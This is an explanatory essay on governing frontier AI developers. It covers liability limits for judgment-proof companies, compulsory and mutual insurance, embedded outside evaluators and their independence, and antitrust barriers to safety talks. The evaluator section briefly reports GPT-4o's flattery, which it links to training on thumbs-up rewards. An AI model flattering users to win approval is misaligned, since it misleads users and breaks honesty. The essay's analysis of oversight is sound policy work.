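Liability of any kind gives too weak an incentive when the loss exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but it has nothing left to pay with. Let Δp be the amount by which a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, L the loss from the disaster and A the company's assets. Then:

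Value of the precaution to society = Δp × L

Value to a company that cares only about money = Δp × min(L, A)

Suppose the company owns $100 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the precaution lowers the yearly chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $100 million to the company. If it costs $300 million a year, the company will not take it, although society would gain a net $700 million a year. If the disaster would cost only $50 billion, the precaution is worth the same to the company as to society, so liability gives the right incentive.

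Raising the damages for the disaster would not help, because the company would already lose everything. Courts could instead award extra damages for smaller accidents caused by the same carelessness, while the company can still pay, but the courts would have to guess how large a disaster each accident might have become. The company could also limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

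### Insurers as regulators

Governments could require developers to insure against such losses. An insurer has a reason to prevent the accidents it pays for, but an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

If the law made the company in the example buy $50 billion of insurance, the precaution would save the insurer $50 million a year in expected claims. The insurer could pass this on as a lower premium, so the precaution would be worth $150 million to the company instead of $100 million, which is still far below $1 billion. If the insurer could not tell whether the company was taking the precaution, it could not offer the discount. The company would then have less reason to prevent accidents that cost under $50 billion, because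 the insurer would pay for them.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of each loss, inspecting their work and refusing to cover careless companies. Some have also paid for safety research. Critics of insurance cite insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to help more with preventing catastrophes that hurt outsiders than with preventing ordinary product faults, which buyers already punish. AI developers seem to have many problems that an insurer could correct. They are racing for market share, an accident at one would damage the reputation of all, and many of their founders are overconfident. Each also has too little reason to fund safety research that its rivals could use.

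Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, covering catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Without a competitor to undercut it, the insurer would have less reason to set premiums too low. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, much as American nuclear operators do, and would therefore want the others to be careful. The law would stop a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk itself. Trout does not expect this arrangement to appear unless the law requires it.

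Developers would have to pay premiums for dangers they can now leave to the public. Established developers could also use the mutual to keep a newcomer out of the market by refusing to insure it. A government could prevent this by making the mutual accept any developer that met published standards. Insurers would have to rely heavily on judgement to set premiums, since they have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

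### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Insurers and regulators need to know what happens inside AI laboratories. Under Amodei's pacing plan, outside evaluators such as METR could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Access to training matters because tests done before release can miss problems that training causes. OpenAI's tests did not catch GPT-4o's flattery, but an evaluator who knew that the company had started using thumbs-up clicks as a reward in training could have asked about that change.

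Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but expects the evaluators to fail, partly because of pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth of that, $80,000, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from funders who are heavily invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

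Karpf also doubts that METR is independent. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's own description of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" rather than audits. That description predates Anthropic's promise of wider access, so it does not show what METR could do now.

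Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, since some of them work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it. American bank supervisors have several advantages over evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation:

| | Bank supervisors | Invited evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The law guarantees it | The developer can withdraw it |
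| **Pay** | A public agency sets it | Donors or the developer may provide it |
| **Powers** | Fines, binding orders and the removal of managers | Reports and public criticism |
| **Taking a job at the company** | The law makes certain senior examiners wait a year | They can move at once unless a contract forbids it |

Even these powers do not guarantee results. Federal Reserve supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank correct them in time.

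Karpf's objections are strongest against voluntary access, because a developer could withdraw it just before an embarrassing report. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, which would answer that objection but leave the problem of pay. A public body could solve that problem fairly cheaply by hiring the evaluators itself and charging developers for them. Twenty evaluators at each of five developers, each paid $400,000 a year, would cost $40 million a year, slightly more than the Alignment Project's entire fund.

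Developers have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry secrets from one to another. But developers could also claim secrecy to hide a fault. A law that gave evaluators access would therefore need to punish leaks without letting a company alone decide what counts as a secret.

### Safety talks without an antitrust exemption

Developers could also share safety information directly, but antitrust law makes them wary of meeting. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to change the law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose structured safety talks among the firms until Congress and the White House have what Hanley and Rao consider real leadership. Hanley is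 a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Others accept the need for talks but think legal risk is a larger obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that stay within stated limits. Congress could model it on an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. But the antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

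Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted government guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would comment on a particular plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or exact numbers, so they show the range of opinion but only roughly how common each view was.

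Lawyers commonly advise competitors who meet to follow a written agenda, bring a lawyer and avoid discussing prices or future products. AI developers could follow the same advice. Each could tell a neutral body about any method that had defeated its safeguards, and the body could pass on the fix without naming the developer. Each company would decide for itself what to do. The developers would bear the modest cost, but if only they received the fix, it would be a club good, and small developers and anyone their models could harm would remain exposed.

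Hiding the source of each report would also make companies more willing to admit faults. If they exchanged release dates as well, each could delay its next model with less fear that a rival would overtake it. Their customers could then argue in court that the safety talks had become an agreement to slow down.
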